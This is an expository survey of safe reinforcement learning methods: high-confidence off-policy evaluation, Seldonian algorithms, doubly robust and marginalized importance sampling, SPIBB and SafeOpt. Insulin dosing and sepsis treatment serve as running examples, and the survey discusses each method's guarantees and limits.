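The first test used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each run had T = 20 decisions, and Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 trajectories under a mediocre behaviour policy. The largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. A ratio of just under 3 at each of the 20 steps is enough to produce this. The largest they observed was about 316, and the sample mean was 0.191.

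| Method | What the margin depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| New theorem | The chosen cap and the sample variance | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | The largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | The largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

All four bounds are valid, but the last two are useless because they are negative and the true value cannot be below 0. Both correspond to a maximum of about 1.5 billion, somewhat below the stated 10^9.4, but this difference does not affect the comparison. The best cap was around 100. With that cap, the theorem's middle term lowers the bound by only about 0.009, and most of the gap between 0.191 and 0.154 comes from the variance and the capping itself. Anderson's inequality also does not depend on the theoretical maximum, but it requires all trajectories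 to come from one behaviour policy.

The second test concerned online advertising, where a company loses money if a new policy performs badly. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator instead of live visitors. Adobe had fitted the simulator to real data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The simulator described each user by 31 numbers, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times in a row, with a reward of 1 for each click.

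Most trajectories contained no clicks. The behaviour policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new policy 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. Thomas and colleagues knew these true values because they could run each policy a million times in the simulator.

With 2 million trajectories of the old policy, the new theorem gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just high enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could realistically collect millions of trajectories, but few hospitals could collect data on that many courses of treatment.

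Later refinements reduced the amount of data needed. One, per-decision importance sampling, multiplies the reward on day t only by the ratios up to day t, since later doses cannot affect earlier rewards. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) applied a version of this to a digital-marketing problem with 100,000 trajectories. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the old policy's observed 0.432%. The old policy's click rate in the earlier test was 0.38%, so the two problems differed and the twentyfold reduction in data does not come from a like-for-like comparison.

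### Searching for a better policy

Evaluating one policy is easier than finding a good one, because a search through many policies tends to pick one that looks good in the data by chance. If a hospital tests two bad policies on the same records, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With 100 bad policies and independent tests, that chance would be 99.4%. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem.

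In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues avoid it by splitting the data. The user chooses a baseline, such as the estimated performance of current practice, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. It sets aside four fifths of the trajectories for a safety test.
2. It searches the remaining fifth for a single candidate policy, preferring those that it predicts will pass the test.
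3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test data. If the bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee holds however thorough or careless the search is. The search does not use the test data, so the one candidate can be tested as if it had been proposed in advance, and a bad candidate passes with probability at most δ. A poor search only makes "No Solution Found" more frequent. In the dosing example, that result means the physicians continue dosing as before.

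The 5% is the chance that the whole procedure returns a policy worse than the baseline, not the chance that a policy which has passed is worse. If a search never finds anything better than current practice, up to one run in twenty will still return a policy, and every policy returned will be worse. A hospital therefore needs some reason besides the certificate to expect that the search can find improvements.

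With little data, the search tends to find candidates that look excellent on the training records and then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by mixing each candidate with the initial policy, as Kakade and Langford did for a different purpose. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time and the two policies have equal weight, the mixture takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the weights by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the training data and checking the result on the rest.

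The procedure can also run repeatedly, with each certified policy collecting data for the next search. Thomas and colleagues call this version Daedalus. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so by the union bound ten rounds at δ = 5% could carry a total risk of up to 50%. In their experiments, they used a variant that reuses test data from earlier rounds. This gives tighter bounds, but earlier test results have influenced which policies the algorithm proposes, so the proof no longer fully applies. They argue that the resulting error is small compared with how conservative the exact bound is.

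### Exact and approximate bounds

The capping theorem relies on no false assumptions, but its bounds are often much lower than they need to be. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried two standard approximations, and they call algorithms that use them "semi-safe". Student's t-test treats the sample mean as normally distributed, an approximation that becomes accurate as the sample grows. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means to estimate the uncertainty.

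They compared the methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, similar to that of weighted returns. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of trials. The exact bound never exceeded it in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size, and in a similar test in his dissertation, Thomas found it slightly above the limit.

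The t-test's lower bound is conservative because a moderate sample usually misses the rare, very large values, which makes the sample mean, and therefore the bound, too low.

On mountain car, the exact bound needed 900 trajectories to certify an improvement, or 400 with cross-validation. In the repeated version, the bootstrap certified improvements with as few as 50. All three methods found an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories. Thomas and colleagues found that the algorithms wrongly certified a policy as safe less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car. They found no errors in a small gridworld or in the advertising simulator.

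The advertising result is weak evidence because it rests on only ten trials per method. A method that made an error in one trial in four would still complete ten trials without an error about 6% of the time. But for a hospital with a few hundred records, an approximate certificate may be the only kind available. The assumption behind it may also be more accurate than others the method already requires, such as that patients do not change over time.

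### Letting the user define harm

The 2015 algorithms guarantee only that a new policy's expected return is at or above a baseline. In insulin dosing, the return combines the harm from high glucose with the harm from low glucose. A new policy that causes more lows could still be certified if it reduces the highs enough.

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the approach so that users can choose what to prevent. Let D be the data, a the learning algorithm and a(D) the policy or other solution it returns. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that positive values are unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

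Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−δ,

and among algorithms that do, the designer looks for one that performs well on the main objective. A user can impose several such constraints at once, each with its own δ. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that satisfy the constraints Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on approximations such as the t-test.

In this framework, the algorithm's designer must make it work for a whole class of possible measures g, while the user only needs to recognise harm when it occurs. For example, a physician could mark each recorded day as −1 if it contained a severe low and 0 otherwise. If g is the average mark under the old policy minus the average under the new one, the constraint is that severe lows must not become more frequent. UMass' *AI Safety*, a website by the same researchers, explains that the guarantee is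 probabilistic because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

The framework also covers single predictions. Thomas and colleagues used it to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05.

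For sequential decisions, they tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on insulin dosing in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The simulated patient ate three meals a day, with random sizes and times. Before each meal, a standard formula gave the dose:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR.

The correction factor CF and the carbohydrate ratio CR differ from person to person. For example, a patient with a CF of 36 and a CR of 10 who has a glucose level of 180 mg/dl, a target of 108 mg/dl and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate would inject (180 − 108)/36 + 60/10 = 2 + 6 = 8 units of insulin.

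The algorithm avoids long products of ratios by treating a whole day of treatment as a single decision. It draws CF and CR at random, uses them for the day, and learns which distribution to draw them from. The importance weight for a day is then a single ratio, the probability of those settings under the new distribution divided by their probability under the old one. With this approach, the algorithm can only choose among fixed formulas, and the records must come from days on which someone varied the settings at random. It also treats each day as an independent run, so it ignores effects that carry over to the next day.

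The user proposes a small number l of candidate distributions, and the algorithm tests all of them on the same data. It corrects for the multiple comparisons with the union bound, allowing each statement a failure probability of δ/(l+1). The extra 1 accounts for the upper bound on the current policy.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials on one simulated adult, comparing the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with a similar one that had no safety constraint. The unconstrained algorithm often returned policies that made low glucose more common, even though its reward function penalised lows. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements using one to five months of data. An algorithm that caused harm in 1.5% of such trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing 200 without a failure, so the experiment supports a low failure rate but does not show that it is zero.

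The certificate applies to this one simulated person, not to an average over many patients. It guarantees safety only relative to the physician's original settings, so if those cause frequent lows, the new settings may cause just as many. The t-test needs more care when the scores are negative, because a sample that misses a rare, heavily weighted day with a severe low makes the new policy look safer than it is. Weights made of a single ratio reduce this danger because they vary less than products of many ratios. Thomas and colleagues stress that they did not design the algorithm for clinical use.

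An average can also hide large differences between good and bad courses. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, extended the approach to the variance of the return. Simply computing the variance of the weighted returns gives the wrong answer, because squaring them also squares the weights. Instead, they use the identity

variance = E[G²] − (E[G])²,

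where G is the return. They estimate E[G²] by weighting each squared return once. For (E[G])² they split the data in half, estimate E[G] separately from each half, and multiply the two estimates, so that no record's weight appears squared. A hospital could then require that a new policy have both a good average and a small spread. The variance estimate still depends on importance sampling, whose own uncertainty can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectories.

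### When the patient changes

All of these certificates assume stationarity, meaning that an action in a given state has the same outcome probabilities in the future as in the past. In their 2015 work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues warned that the guarantees are only approximate if this assumption does not hold. For example, the insulin sensitivity of people with diabetes varies over time, so a policy that would have worked well last year might be dangerous now.

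Chandak and colleagues aimed to certify that a new policy will be no worse than the current one in a particular future run. If the environment can change arbitrarily, past data provide no information about the future, so the method has to assume some limit on change. It is not enough to assume that transition probabilities and rewards change only slightly from one run to the next, because the expected return could still change a lot. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a shift of 0.001 in the transition probabilities allows the expected return to change by up to 9.9 between consecutive runs, out of a maximum of 100.

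The SPIN algorithm starts from the assumption that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend over time. It uses importance sampling to estimate how well the new policy would have done in each past run, then fits a curve through these estimates and extends it to the future run. To measure the uncertainty, SPIN uses a technique called the wild bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve to create alternative histories, then refits the curve to each one.

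The current policy's future performance is also unknown, so SPIN forecasts it. SPIN switches only if the lower bound for the new policy is above the upper bound for the current one, and the probability that each bound fails is at most half of the total allowed failure probability. Chandak and colleagues prove that the confidence intervals reach the intended coverage as the number of past runs goes to infinity, so the guarantee is approximate for any finite number of runs.

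They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests changed with the seasons, and compared it with a similar algorithm that assumed stationarity. The target for both was at most 5% unsafe updates.

| Speed of change | Unsafe updates, SPIN | Unsafe updates, stationary method | Improvement, SPIN | Improvement, stationary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
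| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

SPIN slightly exceeded the 5% limit at the two higher speeds of change, but the stationary method exceeded it by far more at every speed above zero. The stationary method did worst when change was slowest. Fast change makes the data noisy, which widens the confidence intervals, so the algorithm keeps the current policy. The intervals stay narrow when change is slow, and the algorithm assigns high confidence to conclusions that are already out of date. When nothing changed, SPIN achieved less improvement than the stationary method because it was more conservative.

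SPIN also stayed near the 5% limit in simulated diabetes treatment, where the smooth-trend assumption can fail. The method does not cover sudden changes, such as a new illness, or changes that the policy itself causes. A dosing policy can cause such changes. According to Thomas and colleagues, repeated moderate blood-sugar lows alter the brain in ways that make a later dangerous low harder to notice. In 2022, Thomas and several co-authors addressed changes caused by a policy's actions in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments*.

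## From 2016: why long sequences weaken the certificates, and the repairs

The 2015 certificates are valid for sequences of any length, but the amount of data they need can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In a simple example, a hospital's physicians choose between a low and a high dose by tossing a fair coin, and the hospital wants to use their records to judge a new policy that always gives the high dose.

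Each day, the importance weight is multiplied by 2 if the patient received the high dose and by 0 otherwise. After T days, a fraction 2^−T of the courses have a weight of 2^T and the rest have a weight of zero. For T = 20, this gives the one-in-a-million match mentioned earlier, and the matching course has a weight of about a million.

Suppose every patient on the new policy would score 0.8. With a million recorded courses, there is a 39% chance that none of them matches the new policy, in which case the estimate is 0. If exactly one matches, the estimate is 0.84, and if two match, it is 1.68. The estimate is right on average, but reducing its standard error to 0.1 takes about 67 million courses, and each additional day doubles that number.

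Policies that differ less from current practice are easier to judge. If the new policy gives the high dose 60% of the time, the average squared weight grows by a factor of only 1.04 per day. The effective sample size is the number of records divided by the average squared weight, and is roughly the number of unweighted records that would be equally informative. For 1,000 courses, the effective sample size is about 456 after 20 days and about 20 after 100 days.

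### Combining the weights with a model

One way to reduce the variance is to predict what each dose will do and apply the weights only to the prediction errors. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extended this method from contextual bandits to sequences of decisions.

In the single-dose example from the previous section, low doses score 0.6 on average and high doses 0.9, and the new policy gives the high dose 80% of the time. A model that predicts 0.6 for low doses and 0.85 for high doses estimates the new policy's value at 0.80. Physicians gave the high dose to 20% of patients, and those records have a weight of 4. Their average prediction error is 0.05, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.04, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.84. The weight of 4 now multiplies an average error of 0.05 instead of an average score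 of 0.9.

For a course of treatment, the estimator applies the same correction each day, working backwards from the last. Let Q̂(s, a) be the model's prediction of the total future reward after action a in state s, and V̂(s) the average of Q̂(s, a) under the new policy. Without discounting, the estimate from day t onwards is

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

where wₜ is the importance weight for that day alone and D is zero after the last day. The hospital averages D₁ over its records. If the model always predicts zero, this is ordinary per-decision importance sampling.

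The name "doubly robust" comes from settings where the weights must also be estimated, and the estimator approaches the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Jiang and Li assume the weights are known, so their estimator is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the hospital fits the model on separate records. A good model reduces the variance.

They tested the doubly robust estimator on a mountain-car problem with 100 decisions per run, where it was more accurate than importance sampling using the same 5,000 trajectories. They also used it to choose new policies by their lower confidence bounds, which relied on a normal approximation because exact bounds were too pessimistic. When most candidates were good, the doubly robust estimator accepted larger policy changes and gained more than importance sampling. To check that it was not just less cautious, they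 repeated the test with candidates trained to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 trajectories, it was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same confidence setting.

### When no estimator can do better

Even a perfect model cannot remove all of the variance. Jiang and Li proved a lower limit for problems in which the state is the patient's entire history, which they call tree MDPs because two courses that have once diverged never reach the same state again. With a single reward at the end of the course, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one recorded course is at least

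Σ E[(w₁ ⋯ wₜ₋₁)² Var(V(sₜ) | history before t)],

where V is the new policy's true value and t runs from 1 to T+1, the last term covering the randomness of the final outcome. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit if its model is perfect.

In the coin example, suppose half of the patients who receive 20 high doses recover. The last term alone is then 2²⁰ × 0.25, or about 262,000. A standard error of 0.1 still requires about 26 million courses, because only patients who received all 20 high doses provide data on how often such patients recover.

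The theorem covers only unbiased estimators, and a biased one might have a smaller error in a particular problem. But Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) note in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that, in the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimator grows exponentially with the horizon. The hospital can avoid this only if it knows something about the structure of the problem.

The most useful such structure is that different histories can lead to the same state. Jiang and Li proved a second limit for this case, which replaces the product of daily weights with a single ratio. The ratio is how often the new policy reaches a particular state and action on a given day, divided by how often the old policy does. This limit is never higher than the first and can be far lower.

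### Weighting states instead of histories

Suppose that in the coin example a patient's state each morning depends only on the previous day's dose. Patients on the new policy are always in the "after a high dose" state, while the physicians' patients are in it half the time, so the ratio of visits is 2. The ratio for the next high dose is also 2, so a quarter of all patient-days get a weight of 4 and the rest get zero, however long the course is. Patients who received a low dose on day 3 can still provide evidence about day 12.

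Liu and colleagues built an estimator on this idea for problems that continue indefinitely. Let d_e(s) and d_b(s) be the long-run fractions of time that the new and old policies spend in state s. The new policy's average reward is the average, over recorded days, of

[d_e(s) / d_b(s)] × [π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)] × r.

The second ratio is known, but the first depends on states visited by a policy that nobody has run. Liu and colleagues find this unknown ratio, w(s), from a balance condition. Among all recorded steps that start in some state s and end in a given state s′, the average of w(s) times the action ratio must equal w(s′). In the coin example, steps that end in the "after a high dose" state start equally often from each state. The average is (2 × 2 + 0 × 2)/2 = 2, which is the right ratio for that state.

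When there are many states, few recorded steps end in the same one, so the condition cannot be checked state by state. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the imbalance by a test function of s′, average the product over all the data, and look for ratios that bring this average close to zero for every function in a chosen class. If the class contains the new policy's true value function, the largest remaining average limits the error in the estimated reward.

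They tested the method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. On the taxi problem, it was almost as accurate as running the new policy. Longer trajectories made it more accurate, whereas they made standard importance sampling less accurate. But in that test both policies came from the same training run, one after 950 rounds of learning and the other after 1,000, so they may have visited similar states.

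Courses of fixed length need a different calculation, because the mix of states changes from day to day. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, work forwards through the course. They start from the known mix of patients on day 1, use single-day weights to estimate how the new policy would move patients between states, and so obtain the mix on day 2, then day 3, and so on. They proved that the mean squared error is at most

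(4/n) · τₐ τₛ · (Tσ² + T³R²),

where R is the largest expected daily reward, σ² limits its variance, and τₐ and τₛ are the largest action and state ratios. It was, to their knowledge, the first error bound for this problem that grew polynomially with the horizon.

If the total reward over a course is at most 1, and each day contributes at most 1/T, the T³ becomes T. In the coin example with T = 20, both ratios are 2, and the bound guarantees an error of about 0.1 with 32,000 courses, whereas importance sampling needed tens of millions. Xie and colleagues show that their error is within a factor of T of the lower limit for problems where histories can merge.

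These gains depend on the state containing everything about the past that affects the future, and a glucose reading leaves some of that out. Two patients at 110 mg/dl may differ in how much insulin is still active in their bodies, and one may have had several recent lows that make the next one harder to notice. An estimator that pools them assumes they will respond alike, and more records of the same kind will not correct the error. Ordinary importance sampling avoids this assumption if the physicians' dosing probabilities are known, because it weights each patient's whole history. Adding more of the history to the state makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer patients in each state, until every history has its own state and the problem is again a tree.

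Coverage also matters more. Xie and colleagues require the old policy to visit every state that the new policy would visit on the same day. Their error bound also grows with the largest ratios, so a state that is common under the new policy but very rare in the records still makes the estimate unreliable.

### What a value model needs

When there are too many states to count, the hospital has to generalise from similar ones. A common method describes each state and action by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the expected future reward is a weighted sum of them. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proved that even when this assumption holds exactly for every policy and the data cover all the features well, the number of samples needed to judge a policy can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

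A simplified example shows how errors can grow so fast. Suppose each situation in the records has only one active feature, and each feature appears equally often, so the hospital can estimate each feature's weight with an error of ε. The new policy leads to a situation that never occurs in the records, in which all d features are active with a strength of 1/√d. The predicted value of this situation combines d errors, each scaled by 1/√d, so it is off by √d · ε if the errors have the same sign. The prediction for the previous day builds on this value, which multiplies the error by √d again. With four features, the error doubles each day and grows about a millionfold over 20 days.

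The data in this example cover every feature but not the states the new policy reaches. The hospital would need records from policies closer to the new one, or stronger assumptions about how values on successive days are related.

*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) seems to suggest the opposite. It showed that the number of runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy can grow only logarithmically with the horizon. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that it must grow polynomially.

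Here, by contrast, there are few enough states to list in a table, and the learner chooses its own actions, so it can collect data wherever they are missing. Once the algorithm has enough recorded outcomes for each state and action, it can reuse them to assemble a realistic run of a policy it has never tried, taking a fresh recorded outcome at each step. Total reward is at most 1 per run, however long the run is.

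The number of runs the bound requires still grows with the fifth power of the number of states, the fourth power of the number of actions and the inverse cube of the tolerated error. For 10 states, two actions and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to 1.6 billion runs before constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that length alone need not make learning hard, but it does not help a hospital that has only old records and cannot experiment freely.

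### Changing the policy only where the data are plentiful

A hospital that cannot judge an entirely new policy may still be able to improve the current one in a few common situations. In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed a way to find such improvements in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. They start from a set of models of the patient that are all consistent with the data, and choose the policy π that maximises

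min over models M of [η(π, M) − η(π_B, M)],

where η is expected return and π_B is the baseline. If the result is positive, the new policy is better under every plausible model.

The criterion compares the two policies under the same model. Suppose nobody knows how patients respond overnight, and the two policies treat them identically at night. Under an optimistic model, the new policy scores 0.7 and the baseline 0.6, and under a pessimistic one they score 0.5 and 0.4. Comparing the new policy's worst score with the baseline's best would lead us to reject the new policy, since 0.5 is less than 0.6. Comparing them under each model shows that the new policy is always better by 0.1. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, and proposed an approximate algorithm.

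Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published a simpler rule in 2019, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The user sets a count threshold N. If a state-action pair occurs fewer than N times in the data, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions that were taken at least N times in that state.

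Suppose in some state, physicians give a low dose 50% of the time, a medium dose 30% and a high dose 20%, and the records contain 400, 250 and 6 examples of these doses. With N = 50, the new policy still gives the high dose 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, it gives the low or medium dose, whichever has the higher estimated long-run value. The rule keeps the rare dose because the baseline's performance may depend on it.

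Errors about rarely tried actions then affect both policies in the same way, so the records do not need to cover everything. For a problem with S states and A actions, Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

(4V_max / (1−γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)) − (estimated improvement),

where V_max is the largest possible value and γ the discount factor. For a fixed V_max, doubling the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) requires four times as many observations. In the coin example, by contrast, each extra day doubled the data needed.

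The constants are still very large. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, reducing the first term to a tenth of V_max takes a threshold of about 33 million observations. Laroche and colleagues used far lower thresholds in their experiments, so the theorem explains why the method should be safe but does not certify those results. On a small gridworld and on randomly generated MDPs, SPIBB did better than earlier methods on average and in the worst runs. Laroche and colleagues also applied a neural-network version to a navigation task.

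A fixed threshold treats 49 observations very differently from 50. Soft-SPIBB, a variant Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes proposed the same year, allows larger departures from the baseline as the evidence improves. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl et al., 2022) showed that Soft-SPIBB's safety proof does not hold and presented a corrected version with a valid proof. It also found that the safety bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. *More for Less* (Wienhöft et al., 2023) derived tighter bounds that reduce the number of samples SPIBB needs.

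### Do the intervals hold at their stated rate?

Thomas and colleagues had tested their approximate lower bounds by counting how often the bounds were wrong in simulation. The same check works for two-sided intervals, since a 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of cases. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *PERRY* on intervals computed from both real records and a learned model's synthetic trajectories.

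Simply pooling the real and synthetic data gives false confidence. On hospital records of potassium treatment, importance sampling on the pooled data gave an interval from 0.711 to 0.719 for a value that Mandyam and colleagues put at 0.746. The thousands of synthetic treatment courses narrowed the interval but did not correct the model's errors.

Their remedy for estimating a policy's average value is DR-PPI, which follows the doubly robust idea. It averages the returns of simulated courses under the new policy, then adds a correction, the average difference between the weighted returns of real patients and the simulated returns of patients with the same starting state. The hospital fits the simulator on half of the records and computes the correction from the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. On the potassium data, the interval runs from 0.29 to 1.48. It contains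 the policy's value but is 150 times as wide as the pooled interval and no narrower than the one from importance sampling on the real records alone.

DR-PPI's 95% intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of runs across an inventory problem, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot and the potassium data. For a second method, which uses conformal prediction to evaluate a policy from one particular starting state, the range was 92% to 98%. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, or 25 for the robot. Even a method with a true rate of 95% would show 92% or less in 50 runs about a quarter of the time, so there are too few runs to detect small shortfalls.

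The methods failed much more clearly when Mandyam and colleagues gave them slightly wrong probabilities for the old policy. In the inventory problem, the old policy chose each of 11 actions with a probability of about 0.091. The researchers raised the assumed probability of five actions by a fixed amount and lowered that of five others by the same amount.

| Error in each probability | DR-PPI: intervals containing the true value | Conformal method: intervals containing the true value |
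|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 94% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 72% | 80% |

An error of 0.01 changes the weight for a single decision by about 11%. Over the problem's 20 decisions, errors in the same direction can make the combined weight eight to ten times too small or too large. Errors of 0.01 would be hard to avoid in probabilities estimated from physicians' records.

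The guarantee for DR-PPI holds only as the amount of data grows without limit, and it does not account for the bias introduced when Mandyam and colleagues cap very large weights in practice. Some of their comparisons with other methods also need correcting. In their detailed results, they mark an interval from 1,750 to 1,940 as containing a true value of 1,990, and one from −1.28 to 0.92 as containing a true value of 1.

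### Sepsis: thousands of records, few relevant patients

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one of the most studied medical uses of these methods. Intensive-care staff must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a policy learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It chooses among 25 combinations of these treatments every four hours. Using importance sampling, the team estimated that it would do better than the physicians.

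A stay of 72 hours contains 18 such decisions. Suppose the hospital sets aside 3,000 patients for the evaluation, and the new policy has no randomness. If the physicians agreed with it in half of their decisions, the expected number of patients whose whole treatment matches the policy would be 0.01. Even with 80% agreement, it would be only 54. These patients are also unlikely to be typical, since full agreement is most likely in short, uncomplicated stays. Allowing the policy some randomness gives more patients a weight above zero, but most of those weights remain tiny.

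In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, also from 2018, Gottesman and colleagues used sepsis as their main example and warned that the variance of the estimators, and choices about how to summarise a patient's history, can produce misleading estimates of a policy's quality. Reporting the effective sample size next to every estimate is a practical safeguard, because many records and a narrow interval are not reassuring if most of the weight comes from a handful of patients.

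The sepsis test in *PERRY* avoids some of these problems because it uses a simulator, where the old policy and the true value are known. The new policy's true value was −0.56. The DR-PPI interval ran from −1.45 to −0.26, and the importance sampling interval from −1.68 to −0.10. The DR-PPI interval is narrower, but its lower limit would certify the new policy only against a baseline worse than −1.45.

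For real patients, even the "true value" is uncertain. In the potassium test, Mandyam and colleagues used data from patients who had received lower doses to predict the results of a higher-dose policy, then compared the prediction with the average outcome of other patients who had received higher doses. Physicians may have given the higher doses to patients who differed in unrecorded ways, so the comparison cannot fully separate errors in the method from differences between the two groups.

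### Why some mobile-health trials use bandits

Researchers who run their own trials can avoid part of the problem by choosing a simpler learning algorithm. Oralytics is a trial of an app that sends messages encouraging people to brush their teeth. The app decides whether to send a message twice a day for 70 days, or 140 times per participant. These decisions affect one another, since someone who gets too many messages may start to ignore them. Trella and colleagues nevertheless designed the algorithm as a contextual bandit.

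The reasons for using a bandit instead of a full sequential model are mostly statistical. Each participant provides little data, brushing varies a lot from day to day, and the algorithm has to run reliably throughout the trial without anyone adjusting it. A full sequential model would have to estimate how today's message affects every later day. A bandit estimates only the immediate effect, which takes fewer parameters and makes the estimates more stable, but it ignores delayed effects.

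To compensate, the designers put a rough version of the delayed effect into the reward. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for sending a message if the participant has recently received many of them, and the penalty starts sooner if they have been brushing well. HeartSteps, a trial of messages that encourage walking, also combined a bandit with an approximate adjustment for the burden of repeated messages. Such adjustments work only as well as the designers' guess about how the burden builds up, and they do not turn a guarantee for single decisions into one for the whole 70 days.

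Oralytics also keeps the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, so in every kind of situation some participants receive a message and others do not. The app records the exact probabilities. When researchers use the data to evaluate a different rule for a single decision, no weight can exceed 5. For a fixed plan covering all 140 decisions, the largest possible weight would be 5¹⁴⁰, a number with 98 digits.

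## From 2016: exploring only what can be inferred to be safe

Existing records alone cannot show that an untried dose is safe, so a hospital has to try new doses to learn about them. It can do this safely only if it can infer something about their effects from past results. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that a slightly larger dose has only a slightly different effect. A learner can then start from a few actions known to be safe, test the nearest untried ones, and work outwards.

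### One dose at a time

In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind for single decisions. It searches for the input with the best score while avoiding inputs that score below a safety threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended it to handle several safety measures separate from the score. That version suits insulin dosing. The score could be overall glucose control, and the safety measure f(x) could be the lowest glucose level after a dose of x units, with a threshold h of 70 mg/dl.

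SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every dose. The standard deviation is small near doses that the hospital has tested and larger further away. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain how this becomes a guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ, the true function satisfies

μₜ(x) − βₜσₜ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μₜ(x) + βₜσₜ(x)

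for every dose x and every round t. One standard choice is

βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R limits the measurement noise and γₜ₋₁ is the most that t−1 measurements could reveal about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness that the user has to know in advance. With B = 2, R = 1, γₜ₋₁ = 5 and δ = 5%, β is about 6.2.

This statement covers all doses and all rounds together, so the risk doesn't build up with each new test. Every dose that SafeOpt tries is safe if the band contains f, but any number of them may be unsafe if it doesn't.

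SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast f can change. Suppose one extra unit of insulin lowers the patient's lowest glucose by at most 40 mg/dl. The hospital knows that 4 units is safe, and its measurements put the lower edge of the band at that dose at 110. At 5 units, glucose cannot fall below 110 − 40 = 70, so SafeOpt adds every dose up to 5 units to its safe set, the doses it can certify. If tests at 5 units then put the lower edge at 90, the safe set extends to 5.5 units. In each round, SafeOpt tests the dose whose effect is most uncertain among the certified doses that might be the best or might help certify new ones.

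The guarantee applies to f itself, and SafeOpt treats any difference between f and a reading as measurement noise. If the actual effect of a dose varies from day to day, f is only the average effect, and the effect on some days can fall below the threshold.

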